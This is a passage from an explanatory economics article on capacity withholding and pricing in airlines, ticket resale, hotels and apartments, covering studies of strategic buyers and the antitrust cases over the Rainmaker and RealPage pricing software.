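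Liu and van Ryzin prove a more general version of this result. If customers dislike risk at all, a monopolist that can choose and commit to both prices does best by charging a high price early and a low price later, with too little stock to serve everyone at the low price. If the two prices are already fixed, creating a shortage raises profit only when enough customers value the product highly. An error in capacity can reduce profit more than an equal percentage error in price. In one of their examples, a 40% error in the discount price cuts the seller's profit by about 5%, while a 40% error in capacity cuts it by up to 25%.

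Competition weakens the incentive to understock, because a firm that understocks bears the whole cost of its lost sales, while every firm benefits when customers become less willing to wait. With enough sellers, none of them holds stock back, though in one numerical example ten competing sellers still create a shortage.

*Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers* (Board and Skrzypacz, 2016) lets customers arrive over time and choose when to buy, whereas in Liu and van Ryzin's model they are all present from the start. The seller maximizes profit by setting a cutoff at each moment and selling only to buyers who value a unit above it. The cutoff depends only on how many units and how much time remain, so the seller can apply it through posted prices without knowing anything about individual buyers. In a 2011 version by Skrzypacz and Board, where the mix of new buyers stays the same over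 time, the cutoff falls as the deadline approaches and is lower when more stock remains.

Even a seller whose customers are all willing to wait may cut its price towards the end. But it turns away anyone who would pay less than the cutoff, including on the last day. Airlines have less reason to cut fares late than the seller in the 2011 model, because customers who book late tend to be willing to pay more than those who book early.

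### How many air travellers wait

The 100-seat example suggests that a last-day sale backfires only if at least a third of the high-value travellers would wait for it. Li, Granados and Netessine (2013), in *Are Consumers Strategic*, estimated how common such waiting is by combining airlines' posted fares with booking records. Their model separates customers who consider whether the fare might fall from those who look only at today's fare. In the journal version, the share who think ahead ranges from 5.2% to 19.2% across the middle half of markets.

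That would mean only 3 to 12 of the sixty high-value travellers in the example wait for the sale. The airline would then earn between $19,600 and $21,400 with the sale, compared with $18,000 without it. On these numbers, the fear that customers will wait does not explain why airlines refuse to discount.

Refusing to discount on the last day could still be profitable for two reasons. Regular last-day sales might teach many more people to wait, and an estimate made where such sales are rare may not show how many. The example also assumes that all high-value travellers book early, but on the routes Williams studied, business travellers made up close to 80% of the last people to shop for tickets. Many of them would get a cheap last-day fare without having waited for it, and that lost revenue seems to be the larger cost.

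Li and colleagues simulated a promise never to lower fares and found that it is more likely to raise revenue on business routes than on leisure routes, where it could even reduce revenue. They also found that customers who wait do not always hurt the airline. A traveller who waits and then buys a seat that would have flown empty may be worth more than one who sees the first fare and gives up.

### Baseball tickets get cheaper before the game

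People who resell baseball tickets also face a deadline, and they do cut their prices as it approaches. Sweeting (2012), in *Dynamic Pricing Behavior in Perishable Goods Markets*, studied Major League Baseball tickets on eBay and StubHub in 2007. In the month before a game, prices fell by nearly half of face value, or about $20 a seat. Individual sellers who still had their tickets started well above face value and cut their asking prices by more, typically by 85% to 90% of face value.

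A simple model explains most of this. The seller's best price is a mark-up plus the value of keeping the tickets and trying to sell them later. That value shrinks as the chances to sell run out, so the price should fall. For a typical listing, Sweeting calculates that the best price drops from 202% of face value about eight weeks before the game to 143% five days before.

Compared with asking a low price throughout, this strategy lowers the chance of selling the tickets from 95% to 85% but raises the seller's expected payoff by 16%. Even a very small seller therefore benefits on average from risking unsold tickets, because a better offer may come along. The seller holds tickets back early to reserve them for such an offer, not to raise the market price.

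These sellers have little reason to worry about teaching buyers to wait. About 88% of them offered only one set of tickets at a given face value for a given game, and thousands of other listings shaped what buyers expected. Sweeting found no sign that a seller's high price today brought more buyers to the same tickets later. By contrast, the baseball teams sell tickets to the same fans every season, and in 2007 all but one of them kept their own prices fixed as the game approached.

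An airline that refuses a cheap sale on the last evening to protect its other fares is withholding capacity by the small-seller test, because the owner of a single seat would accept that sale if no better buyer was likely to come. But the baseball data cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the airlines' size, because demand for a typical baseball listing stayed about the same as the date approached, unlike demand for a flight.

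Many baseball fans bought early even though prices fell predictably. Half of all purchases were made more than ten days before the game. Buyers in New York bought tickets for a Boston Red Sox game about six days earlier than buyers in central Boston, probably because they had a trip to arrange. Air travellers also have hotels and time off to arrange, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that only a small share of them wait for a better fare.

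### Fewer seats in the first place

An airline can remove the temptation to discount by flying a smaller plane. With 60 seats instead of 100, the airline in the example still earns $18,000 and has nothing left to sell on the last day. The forty people who would have paid $100 each, or $4,000 in total, still don't fly, but now the plane leaves full. If the larger plane would have cost over $4,000 more to fly, the smaller one is also better for society. If it would have cost less, the airline has withheld seats worth providing.

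Managers, rather than booking software, decide whether to cut capacity. They can cancel flights, switch to smaller aircraft, retire planes early, delay deliveries of new ones or move planes to international routes. Court documents from a case against American Airlines describe managers deciding within days to add or drop flights, with the changes taking effect two or three weeks later.

In the early 2000s, executives at US airlines began to call this kind of restraint "capacity discipline" on earnings calls, the public calls where managers discuss quarterly results with analysts. On a 2011 call, United said, "the traffic that we're missing is the low yield price-sensitive traffic", which in the example would be the people willing to pay $100.

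One airline gains little by cutting seats on a route if its rivals then add some. American complained in a call about the last quarter of 2002 that small cuts "on its own" would not fix the industry's excess capacity and would put it at a competitive disadvantage. In 2008, Alaska Airlines called for proportionate cuts by all carriers in each market. It said it would make some cuts first, see how competitors responded, and reverse the cuts if its competitive position worsened.

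In July 2015 *The Washington Post* reported that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether American, Delta, Southwest and United had colluded to limit seats. Passengers filed a class action against the same four airlines, alleging that they had used public statements to coordinate and police capacity cuts. American and Southwest had settled by 2021.

### Testing whether the talk went with fewer seats

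Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested the allegation in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, using transcripts of 520 earnings calls by 11 airlines between 2002 and 2016. They searched for the phrase "capacity discipline", and also read 248 transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP, counting those in which all three found the same idea. The idea appeared in 41% of calls by the "legacy" carriers, the older airlines such as American, Delta and United, but in 7% of Southwest's.

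They then matched the calls to monthly government data on the seats each airline offered on each route. Suppose Delta and United are the only legacy carriers on a route. If both talked about capacity discipline in their April calls, the route counts as one with coordinated talk from May to July. The analysis compares each airline's seats on a route with its seats there at other times, after adjusting for changes in that airline's overall size and for trends at both airports.

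When every legacy carrier on a route had talked about capacity discipline, each airline offered about 2.0% fewer seats on average, or 1.5% fewer in a stricter comparison that holds fixed which airlines served the route. Fares were about 0.6% higher, although that estimate is less certain. The 2.0% reduction is modest for any one flight, but it is more than half the size of the average change in seats on similar routes where the carriers did not all talk about capacity discipline, which was 3.7%.

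Airlines might simply have been telling investors that they planned to shrink. If so, an airline should also cut seats when it is the only one talking about capacity discipline, or when it has no competitor on the route. Aryal and colleagues checked both cases and several others.

| Who talked about capacity discipline | Change in seats |
|---|---|
| All legacy carriers on the route | −2.0% |
| Only the airline whose seats are measured | +1.7% |
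| All legacy carriers except one | No clear change |
| Every legacy carrier except the one whose seats are measured | No clear change |
| An airline with no competitor on the route | +2.6%, or no clear change when compared only with other such routes |

The fourth row of the table covers another innocent explanation, that airlines were sharing honest news about weak demand. If so, an airline that heard such news from all its rivals should have cut its own seats even if it had said nothing itself, but airlines in that position did not. Other terms that often came up alongside capacity discipline, such as "weakness" and "slow", were not associated with fewer seats either. The main result hardly changed when a research assistant classified the transcripts independently, or when software classified them automatically.

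This pattern fits coordination better than it fits either innocent explanation, but Aryal and colleagues warn that it does not prove collusion. Airlines chose when to talk, and something the analysis missed could have affected both what they said and how they scheduled flights. The result also depends on how one defines a route. The effect disappears if all the airports in a city count as one, and it returns, at about 1.9%, only when New York and Washington, the two cities with three airports each, are left out.

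The reduction also disappeared after news of the federal investigation broke in July 2015. From then until the data end in September 2016, coordinated talk was associated with about 6% more seats. Executives may have become more careful, but this estimate is based on little more than a year of schedules.

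## Hotels that accept empty rooms rather than lower rates

A hotel has the same number of rooms every night, whereas an airline can fly a smaller plane, so a hotel's unsold rooms show up in its own figures. Hotels track three numbers. Occupancy is the share of available rooms sold on a given night. The average daily rate is room revenue divided by the number of rooms sold. Revenue per available room (RevPAR) is room revenue divided by all available rooms, sold or not, so it equals occupancy times the average daily rate.

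### Two hotels with the same score

Suppose a 100-room hotel fills 60 rooms at $200 a night and 80 rooms at $150. It takes in $12,000 either way, so its revenue per available room (RevPAR) is $120 at both rates, and a manager judged on RevPAR has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if each occupied room costs $40 in cleaning, laundry and commissions, the owner makes $9,600 at the higher rate and $8,800 at the lower one.

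The 20 guests who stay away at $200 would each have paid at least $150 for a room that costs $40 to provide. If their valuations are spread evenly between $150 and $200, the higher rate earns the owner an extra $800 and wastes $2,700 of value.

Money that guests spend outside their rooms can make it more profitable to fill more rooms. If each occupied room also brings in $100 of profit from a restaurant or casino, the fuller hotel makes $16,800 and the emptier one $15,600. RevPAR leaves out both this spending and the cost of serving guests, so a system that maximizes it can leave too few or too many rooms empty, even from the owner's point of view.

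Trade advice tends to favour higher rates. HSMAI (2020), an association for hotel sales and marketing staff, cites research with the data company STR in which hotels that focused on rate had higher RevPAR than hotels that focused on occupancy, whatever the state of the economy. This may be partly because well-placed hotels can hold their prices while worse ones have to discount, so a worse hotel would not necessarily gain by holding its price too.

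### Software that filled more rooms

Pricing software sometimes recommends discounts to fill rooms. Revenue Analytics (2025), which sells such software, retells the story of the Munich Marriott during Oktoberfest. Hotels there generally raised rates for the festival and closed all discounts, but Marriott's forecasting system recommended leaving some open for guests whose stays also covered the quieter nights before and after the peak.

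This can raise revenue. Suppose one guest would pay $300 for the busiest night alone, while another would pay $150 a night for that night and the nights on either side. The second guest pays $450, and two of those nights might otherwise have gone unsold. In Munich the average rate fell by 11.7% and revenue rose by 12.3%, which implies that the hotel sold about 27% more room nights. These figures come from a vendor's account of one festival at one hotel, with no comparison hotel.

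A controlled field experiment gives better evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pilot at five hotels of China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about two thousand hotels. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from the results of its earlier choices, recommended an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the date and on revenue per room relative to the base rate. A second program then divided the remaining rooms among customer groups so that the average discount did not exceed the recommended level.

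Revenue per available room (RevPAR) rose by an average of 11.8% across the five hotels, and the gains grew during the pilot. Some hotels gained through higher occupancy and others through higher rates. The program had the same target in every hotel, so the target alone did not determine whether more rooms would fill. The designers had ruled out average discounts deeper than 30%, which limited how far any hotel could cut rates to fill rooms.

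### A luxury hotel that found its software too cheap

*Optimal Dynamic Hotel Pricing* (Rust and Cho, 2018) studies 37 months of confidential reservation records from a luxury hotel in a major US city. The records include every booking and cancellation, and the rates the hotel quoted for each future date. Rust and Cho built a model of a hotel that sets the best price for each date as bookings come in. They estimated the model's unknown quantities, such as how strongly customers respond to price, by adjusting them until simulated bookings and prices resembled the real ones.

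Rates could rise steeply in the last few days before dates the managers expected to sell out, and generally drifted down as quieter dates approached. The hotel's rates also moved closely with those of its competitors, and were close to what it would have charged by simply undercutting their average by a fixed percentage. Under the model's best policy, however, the hotel should charge well above its competitors when it expects to sell out.

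According to the model, cutting the rate in the last few days before a quiet date to fill more rooms does not raise revenue unless competitors cut theirs. Suppose, for example, that a hotel can sell 36 rooms at $180 while its rivals charge $200, and each $5 off its rate brings one more booking. Cutting to $165 sells 39 rooms but lowers revenue from $6,480 to $6,435. Now suppose the rivals cut to $160, so that the hotel can sell only 30 rooms at $180. Cutting to $165 then sells 33 rooms and raises revenue from $5,400 to $5,445. Neither result depends on how many rooms are empty, as long as there are enough for the extra bookings.

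Rust and Cho conclude that the hotel was competing rather than colluding, because its rates were a sensible response to demand and its rivals' rates. If every hotel in a market responds this way, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no hotel can earn more by changing only its own price. Hotels can still withhold rooms in such an equilibrium, so this one may have done so without colluding.

The hotel also had revenue management software, but its managers regularly ignored the recommended rates, which they thought were too low, and charged more. The model predicts the managers' actual rates accurately, but this is weak evidence that the managers were right and the software wrong, because the model assumes that the hotel prices optimally. In a study of a large airline, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that this assumption can be misleading.

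### Family hotels that follow the recommendations

Managers of smaller hotels may be more willing to accept the software's recommended rates. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels over about 14 months. Eight were at resorts, and most were family-run, with about 50 rooms each. An outside company supplied software meant to maximize each hotel's revenue and charged a fee that depended on the expected increase. The managers could log in each day, look at the recommendations and decide which of their own rates to change.

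The managers followed the software's recommendations closely but late. A standard room cost €160.53 a night on average, compared with a recommended €161.08. For suites, the managers charged €210.61, about 2% less than recommended. They spent only a small part of their working week on pricing, and on average they changed the rate for a given room type and date once a month.

Garcia and colleagues used the delay to measure how guests respond to price. Hotels raise their rates when demand is strong, so high rates and high sales tend to go together, which can make it look as if higher prices attract guests. But when demand rises and the manager waits several days before acting on a new recommendation, the hotel sells at the old rate and then at the new one under similar demand, so the difference in bookings shows the effect of the price.

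Rates at these hotels stayed roughly flat as the arrival date approached, unlike the baseball ticket prices that Sweeting studied. Guests who booked very early were the most sensitive to price, and those who booked 21 to 50 days ahead were the least sensitive, so the hotels had some reason not to discount later. At the largest hotel, about a third of customers were willing to delay booking in the hope of a better rate. That share is far higher than Li and colleagues found among air travellers in most markets, and it gives the hotel a stronger reason to avoid predictable last-minute discounts.

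Guests booked only 36% of standard rooms and 26% of suites on average, by the study's measure of capacity use. Most of the hotels were seasonal resorts, and many of their rooms may have attracted no guests in spring and autumn at any price that covered costs.

### Mergers that raised occupancy

Kalnins, Froeb and Tschantz (2017), in *Can Mergers Increase Output?*, found that hotel mergers raised occupancy in markets with uncertain demand. If market power leads hotels to hold rooms back, one would instead expect occupancy to fall when two nearby hotels merge.

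Pooling risk can explain this. Suppose two hotels each face the same late demand and the same two prices as the airline in the Littlewood's rule example. If they were run separately, each would protect 37 rooms, and about 16 of the 74 protected rooms would stay empty on an average night.

Now suppose one company owns both hotels and late guests will accept a room in either. Late demand for the pair averages 60 rooms, with a standard deviation of about 14 rather than 20, because a bad night at one hotel often coincides with a better night at the other. Under Littlewood's rule, the company protects about 70 rooms for late guests, of which about 12 stay empty on average. It can sell about four more rooms early at the low rate without running short of rooms for late guests more often than before.

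The saving depends on the two hotels having good and bad nights at different times. If the same conventions and storms affect both, a merger does not reduce the risk. The merged company also has more market power and so more to gain from raising its rates. The net effect on occupancy depends on both the lower risk and the greater market power, and the study suggests that in uncertain markets the lower risk can matter more. Guests may still pay more, since a hotel can fill more rooms by matching guests to them better, without lowering its prices.

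Hotels can also pool information without merging, by sending their booking data to the same software company. The shared data might help them fill rooms by improving their forecasts, but it might also help them keep rates up together, as guests have claimed in a series of lawsuits.

### Claims about shared software

Casino-hotels have used Rainmaker, a set of programs that forecast demand and recommend room rates. The software company Cendyn bought it in 2019. In 2023 guests sued Cendyn and several hotel companies, first over rooms in Las Vegas (*Gibson v. Cendyn*) and then over rooms in Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*). Both groups of guests alleged a breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), which supported the guests, the Las Vegas complaint alleged that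 the software's recommendations reduced occupancy and raised prices.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, described the Atlantic City claims in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The guests allege that the casino-hotels used to rent rooms cheaply to attract gamblers, but had switched to raising rates together by mid-2018. Each hotel's booking system allegedly sent its private prices and occupancy to Rainmaker continuously. The program allegedly combined them with competitors' data and sent back new rates several times a day, which the hotel's system loaded automatically. Staff could override a rate, but they allegedly needed special permission, and Cendyn allegedly scored each hotel on how often its staff overrode rates. The guests allege that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

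The guests' figures are consistent with withholding. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy at the hotels fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, which would raise room revenue by about 19%. US consumer prices rose by roughly 14% over that period, so room rates rose by about 9% after inflation.

Other causes could produce the same figures. Higher cleaning and labour costs make an occupied room less profitable, and a hotel can decide independently that it has been discounting too much. One defendant, the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern. Its occupancy mostly rose and its rates showed no clear trend, although the guests say it used the same software.

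The guests' argument is stronger against casino-hotels than it would be against ordinary hotels. A guest who gambles is worth more than the room rate, as in the 100-room example with $100 of outside spending, so a casino-hotel with falling occupancy has an extra reason to discount. The Third Circuit cited state reports that put casinos at about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and rooms at 11%. By 2019 the shares were about 55% and 19%. The court could think of no explanation except collusion for hotels that kept their rates up in these conditions.

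Another possibility is that a casino-hotel gave its pricing to a program that counted only room revenue. Such a program would set rates too high for the business as a whole, even with no data from competitors. The owner would then have reason to override it, so a 90% acceptance rate would be puzzling unless the owner had not noticed the loss or found overriding too difficult. The hotel Rust and Cho studied also kept its rates up on quiet nights without colluding, but its managers were rejecting recommendations they considered too low.

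### What the courts decided

The courts have so far ruled on whether the complaints describe an illegal agreement, but not on whether the software caused hotels to leave rooms empty. A trial judge dismissed the Las Vegas guests' case in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for Nevada and other western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025. Judge Carlos Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) holds that competing hotels do not break Section 1 merely by each buying a licence for software that recommends prices. The hotels remained free to reject the recommendations. *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (Arcieri, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined on 20 April 2026 to hear the guests' appeal. That left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

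According to Soloway and Mohler's *Emerging Antitrust Implications of AI for the Hospitality Industry*, guests brought similar suits over three other products, and courts had dismissed all of them by November 2025. One of the products, IDeaS, is also a pricing program. The other two, STR and Demand360, let hotels compare their performance with that of their competitors. The courts found no plausible agreement among the hotels themselves.

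In the Demand360 case, the judge also objected that the hotels had shared occupancy data rather than prices, which made the link to price-fixing too remote. Economically, the link is closer than that suggests. A hotel that knows its rivals are nearly full can raise its rate with less risk, because they have few rooms with which to undercut it. If it knows they are half empty, it can tell whether they are keeping their rates up despite having rooms to sell. But that knowledge can also encourage a hotel to cut its rate before its rivals do, so shared occupancy data does not prove that the hotels agreed on anything.

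In the Atlantic City case, US antitrust agencies backed the guests' theory in early 2024. They argued that competitors can fix prices by handing pricing to a common algorithm, even if they never talk to each other and the algorithm only makes recommendations (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *The Perils of Algorithmic Pricing*). The trial judge dismissed the case that September, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing get past that stage (Arnold & Porter, *Leaving Las Vegas*, 2026).

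The two appeals courts judged different allegations. Morgan Lewis notes in *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) that the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired through Cendyn as a central "hub", and did not allege that the hotels exchanged confidential data. The Atlantic City guests alleged both. The Third Circuit compared the software to a man named Bob who collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tells each one what to charge. An algorithm probably can't legally do this if a person can't.

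At this stage a court has to treat the complaint's factual claims as true. The Third Circuit held only that the guests had described a plausible conspiracy, and said it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works. According to *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (A&O Shearman, 1 September 2026), the case was sent back to the trial court. To win there, the guests would need evidence for their allegations, including that Rainmaker used one hotel's private bookings to set another hotel's rates. Apartment tenants have made similar claims about landlords' rent-setting software.

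## Apartments left vacant for higher rent

Rainmaker, the company whose software features in the casino-hotel lawsuits, also owned Lease Rent Options (LRO), a program for setting apartment rents. LRO's main rival was YieldStar, owned by the Texas software company RealPage. By 2019, landlords were using pricing software for about a third of the apartments in professionally managed buildings across 50 US metropolitan areas, and nearly all of that software came from these two product lines.

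### How airline methods reached landlords

Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main architects, had been director of revenue management at Alaska Airlines, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. RealPage hired him in 2004 to improve software it had bought from Camden Property Trust, a large landlord. Roper built a database of information from RealPage's clients so that the program could use the rents nearby competitors actually received rather than those they advertised. LRO's main developer, Donald Davidoff, relied on public market data instead, to avoid concerns about collusion. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

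Before landlords used rent-setting software such as YieldStar, leasing agents usually cut the rent to fill an empty apartment. In an early test, staff at the landlord Camden wanted to discount some Houston townhouses because of construction on the street behind them. YieldStar recommended raising the rent, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. After Camden introduced the software, its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, but its revenue grew by 7.4%.

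RealPage also told investors that landlords could earn more with fewer tenants. On a 2017 earnings call, its chief executive, Steve Winn, described a company with more than 40,000 apartments that used to aim for 97% or 98% occupancy in its leading markets. With YieldStar, it operated at 95% and increased its revenue by 3% to 4%. If occupancy fell from 97.5% to 95%, rents must have risen by about 6% or 7%, and up to 1,000 more apartments stood empty. But Winn was promoting his own product, and some of that increase may have come from a general rise in rents.

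Managers could reject the recommendations, but former RealPage employees told ProPublica that managers adopted as many as 90% of them. At one building near Dallas, the program recommended steep rent increases and leasing "slowed down to a crawl", its manager said. The staff objected, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. RealPage says that its software prioritizes a building's own supply and demand over competitors' rents and recommends lower rents when demand drops.

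### Why a landlord might wait for a better tenant

A landlord can keep an apartment vacant indefinitely, whereas an airline can hold a seat for a better customer only until the plane leaves. Renting the apartment today gives up the chance of a better tenant next month. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, call the value of that chance the option value of spare capacity.

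Suppose a landlord can rent an apartment today for $1,500 a month, or leave it empty for a month and then rent it for $1,650. Over twelve months, waiting brings in eleven payments of $1,650, or $18,150, which is $150 more than the $18,000 from twelve payments of $1,500.

But waiting pays on average only if the chance of finding a tenant at $1,650 is above 91%. If nobody offers that and the apartment rents for $1,500 after the empty month, the landlord collects only $16,500 for the year. If tenants usually stay for two years at the same rent, a chance of about 43% is enough, because the landlord then receives the extra $150 for 23 months.

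A flat kept empty to wait for a higher rent is a reserve, because someone who owned only that flat would also wait. A landlord with 300 flats in one neighbourhood may also keep a flat empty because filling it would mean lower rents on the others, which is withholding. The two kinds of vacancy look the same in an occupancy report.

### Many small landlords using one program

Most American landlords are small compared with the cities they operate in. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) finds that the index for apartment building ownership is below 80 in each of ten large cities, equivalent to more than 125 owners of equal size. If all landlords who use the same pricing program count as one firm,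 the index for Seattle approaches 3,000, equivalent to three or four firms of equal size.

In the earlier example of 15 hotel owners with ten rooms each, an owner who closed one room lost $41. But the other 14 owners would gain $1 on each of their 140 rooms, so the group would be $99 better off. A program that set all 15 owners' prices to maximize their combined revenue would therefore keep closing rooms until 50 of the 150 were empty.

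Whether rent software does this depends partly on which elasticity of demand it uses. A landlord maximizes profit by setting marginal revenue, p(1 − 1/e), equal to the cost c of one more tenancy, which gives a rent of

p = c × e/(e − 1)

If an apartment costs the landlord $1,000 a month and demand for the building has an elasticity of 3, the most profitable rent is $1,500. When all the landlords who use RealPage's program raise their rents together, their tenants have fewer cheaper places to go, so the elasticity might be only 2.5 and the most profitable rent $1,667. RealPage says it uses pooled, anonymized rent data to help estimate elasticity. Calder-Wang and Kim could not establish whether the program calculates rents from the elasticity for a single building or for all its users together.

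### Rents and vacancies before and after 2010

To look for signs of coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings and 7.2 million apartments. They relied on archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used the software. Companies using it managed 10% of the apartments in 2009, 25% in 2011 and 34% in 2019, when all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

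The software could affect rents by helping landlords react faster to changes in demand or by setting rents that maximize its users' joint profit. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Comparison | If the software only reacts faster | If users' rents maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and higher occupancy | Users have the same or higher rents and lower occupancy |
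| Users and non-users in a recovery | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy | Users have the same or higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users with many or few neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | More neighbours on it means higher rents and lower occupancy |

In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, users charged nearly 4% less than non-users with similar buildings in the same city. Their occupancy was about 0.4 percentage points higher, though this difference is not statistically significant in the study's preferred method. By 2015, users charged 2.7% more and had 0.7 points lower occupancy, so they earned about 2% more rent per available flat. Landlords using the same kind of program therefore cut rents when demand was weak and accepted more vacancies when it was strong.

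The recession result supports the first explanation, while the recovery result fits both. In 2017 the occupancy gap was again 0.7 percentage points, which would amount to about 15,000 extra empty flats across the 2.2 million whose landlords then used the software. Landlords did not withhold all of these. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 20% to 30% below the most profitable level during the recovery, so non-users may have kept their buildings fuller because they were slow to raise rents.

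The third comparison gives more support to joint profit maximization. When the share of flats using YieldStar in a neighbourhood rose by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users there charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy was about 0.4 points lower. For LRO, the changes were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The share of flats using the other program made no clear difference. The results were weaker when Calder-Wang and Kim compared larger areas, defined by zip code.

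Higher local costs could also push rents up and occupancy down. For YieldStar users, the loss of tenants roughly cancels the gain in rent, which is puzzling. Successful coordination should have raised their profits, and with revenue roughly flat, that would require substantial savings from serving fewer tenants. The estimates are imprecise enough that revenue may also have risen somewhat.

### Testing for joint profit maximization

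Calder-Wang and Kim then ran a more formal test on data from the ten cities. They first estimated how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent, and where those tenants would go. Demand for a typical building had an elasticity of about 3. For all the buildings in the data combined, it was only 1.3, because tenants had fewer alternatives if every building raised its rent.

They used these estimates to calculate two possible markups for each building, one that would maximize the owner's own profit and one that would maximize the joint profit of everyone using the same program. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two possible figures for the cost of one more tenancy. For example, at a rent of $1,800 and an elasticity of 3, an owner maximizing its own profit would have a markup of $600, which implies a cost of $1,200. If the markup for joint profit were $625, the implied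 cost would be $1,175.

The test is which set of implied costs behaves more like real costs. Similar buildings nearby should affect a landlord's markup, because tenants can move to them, but should not affect the cost of an extra tenancy. If the implied costs change with nearby competition, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximization fitted better among users of YieldStar and among users of LRO, with test statistics between 2.2 and 2.9, above the usual threshold of about 2. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. Nor was there significant evidence of full coordination among all of RealPage's customers after it bought LRO, perhaps because the company kept the two programs separate. The purchase had no detectable effect on rents or occupancy.

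In 2019, the average markup was $24.90 a month higher under joint profit maximization, or 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this to 4.2 million apartments across the country and estimate a total of about $1.5 billion a year. But 4.2 million × $24.90 × 12 is only about $1.25 billion. Even that figure is rough, because it combines a 2019 markup from ten cities with a 2023 national apartment count.

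In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim gave a headline figure of $53 a month, which would come to about $2.7 billion a year. The figure assumes that all of RealPage's customers coordinated fully after the purchase of LRO, an assumption their test did not significantly favour.

Most of this money is a transfer from tenants to landlords, not deadweight loss. Even if landlords withheld all 15,000 extra empty apartments in 2017, and each was worth $1,500 a month to a tenant, the deadweight loss would be about $270 million a year, roughly a fifth of the $1.25 billion. The true loss is probably smaller, since some vacancies were useful and many people who were turned away found homes elsewhere.

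### What the test cannot prove

The test shows which of two models fits the rents better, but the better-fitting model can still be wrong. The test also can't show how landlords arrived at those rents. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest several possibilities. Someone may have programmed the software to maximize joint profit, or learning algorithms may have arrived at higher prices. The software may also have underestimated the elasticity of demand because rents, like hotel rates, tend to be high when demand is strong. If all the users relied on the same mistaken estimate, they would charge too much without planning to coordinate.

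The test result for LRO makes the mechanism harder to identify. Davidoff designed LRO to run without competitors' private data, but the test favours joint profit maximization among its users too. Landlords may be able to reach coordinated rents without sharing private data, or the test may be detecting something else that users of the same program have in common.

The test also largely leaves out the value of waiting for a better tenant. An elasticity of 3 and a rent of $1,800 imply that one more tenancy costs $1,200 a month, which seems high for a flat that already exists. Part of that figure may be the option value of keeping the flat available. Calder-Wang and Kim let costs rise as a building fills up, but otherwise treat waiting as minor because one empty day is small compared with a year's lease and high-paying tenants do not generally arrive last.

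They had no access to the programs and do not claim that anyone broke the law. In their slides, they describe the result as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

### When most buildings are already full

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when most apartments are occupied. In their model, tenants arrive at random and stay for an uncertain time. New tenants can choose only among buildings with vacancies. Froeb and colleagues compare landlords who set rents using only their own occupancy, those who can see everyone's occupancy, and those who maximize joint profit.

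Sharing profits gives landlords an extra reason to raise rents, but that reason is weaker when occupancy is high. Suppose a rent increase drives ten tenants out of one building, and four of them want to move to a rival's. Landlords who share profits do not count those four as lost, so they have a reason to raise rents further than separate landlords would. If the rival has only one vacant apartment, only one of the four can move there, and the extra reason is much weaker.

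In their column with Michael Doane, Froeb and colleagues use this argument to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only about 1.5% of rent. Average US apartment occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, so they conclude that there was little to gain from coordination.

Rents may be high even if landlords don't coordinate and would gain little by doing so. When rivals are nearly full, each landlord can raise its own rent without losing many tenants to them. Occupancy also depends partly on the rents landlords choose. When the company in Winn's example moved from 97.5% to 95% occupancy, it doubled its share of empty flats.

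In the model, software can also help fill apartments. Landlords who see their rivals' occupancy cut rents when those rivals have space and raise rents when they are full, and this sharper competition lowers rents on average. Better forecasts also help, because a landlord who knows more about future demand needs fewer spare apartments. Similarly, in the two-fare airline example, if the standard deviation of late demand fell from 10 seats to 5, the airline would protect about 33 seats instead of 37, and about 4 of them would fly empty instead of 8.

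These predictions come from computer simulations rather than rental records. Calder-Wang and Kim's data show the opposite for most of the 2010s, when users had lower occupancy than non-users, and lower still where more neighbours used the same program. Better forecasts may have helped fill some flats, but other effects of the software seem to have outweighed this benefit. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

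### The White House estimate

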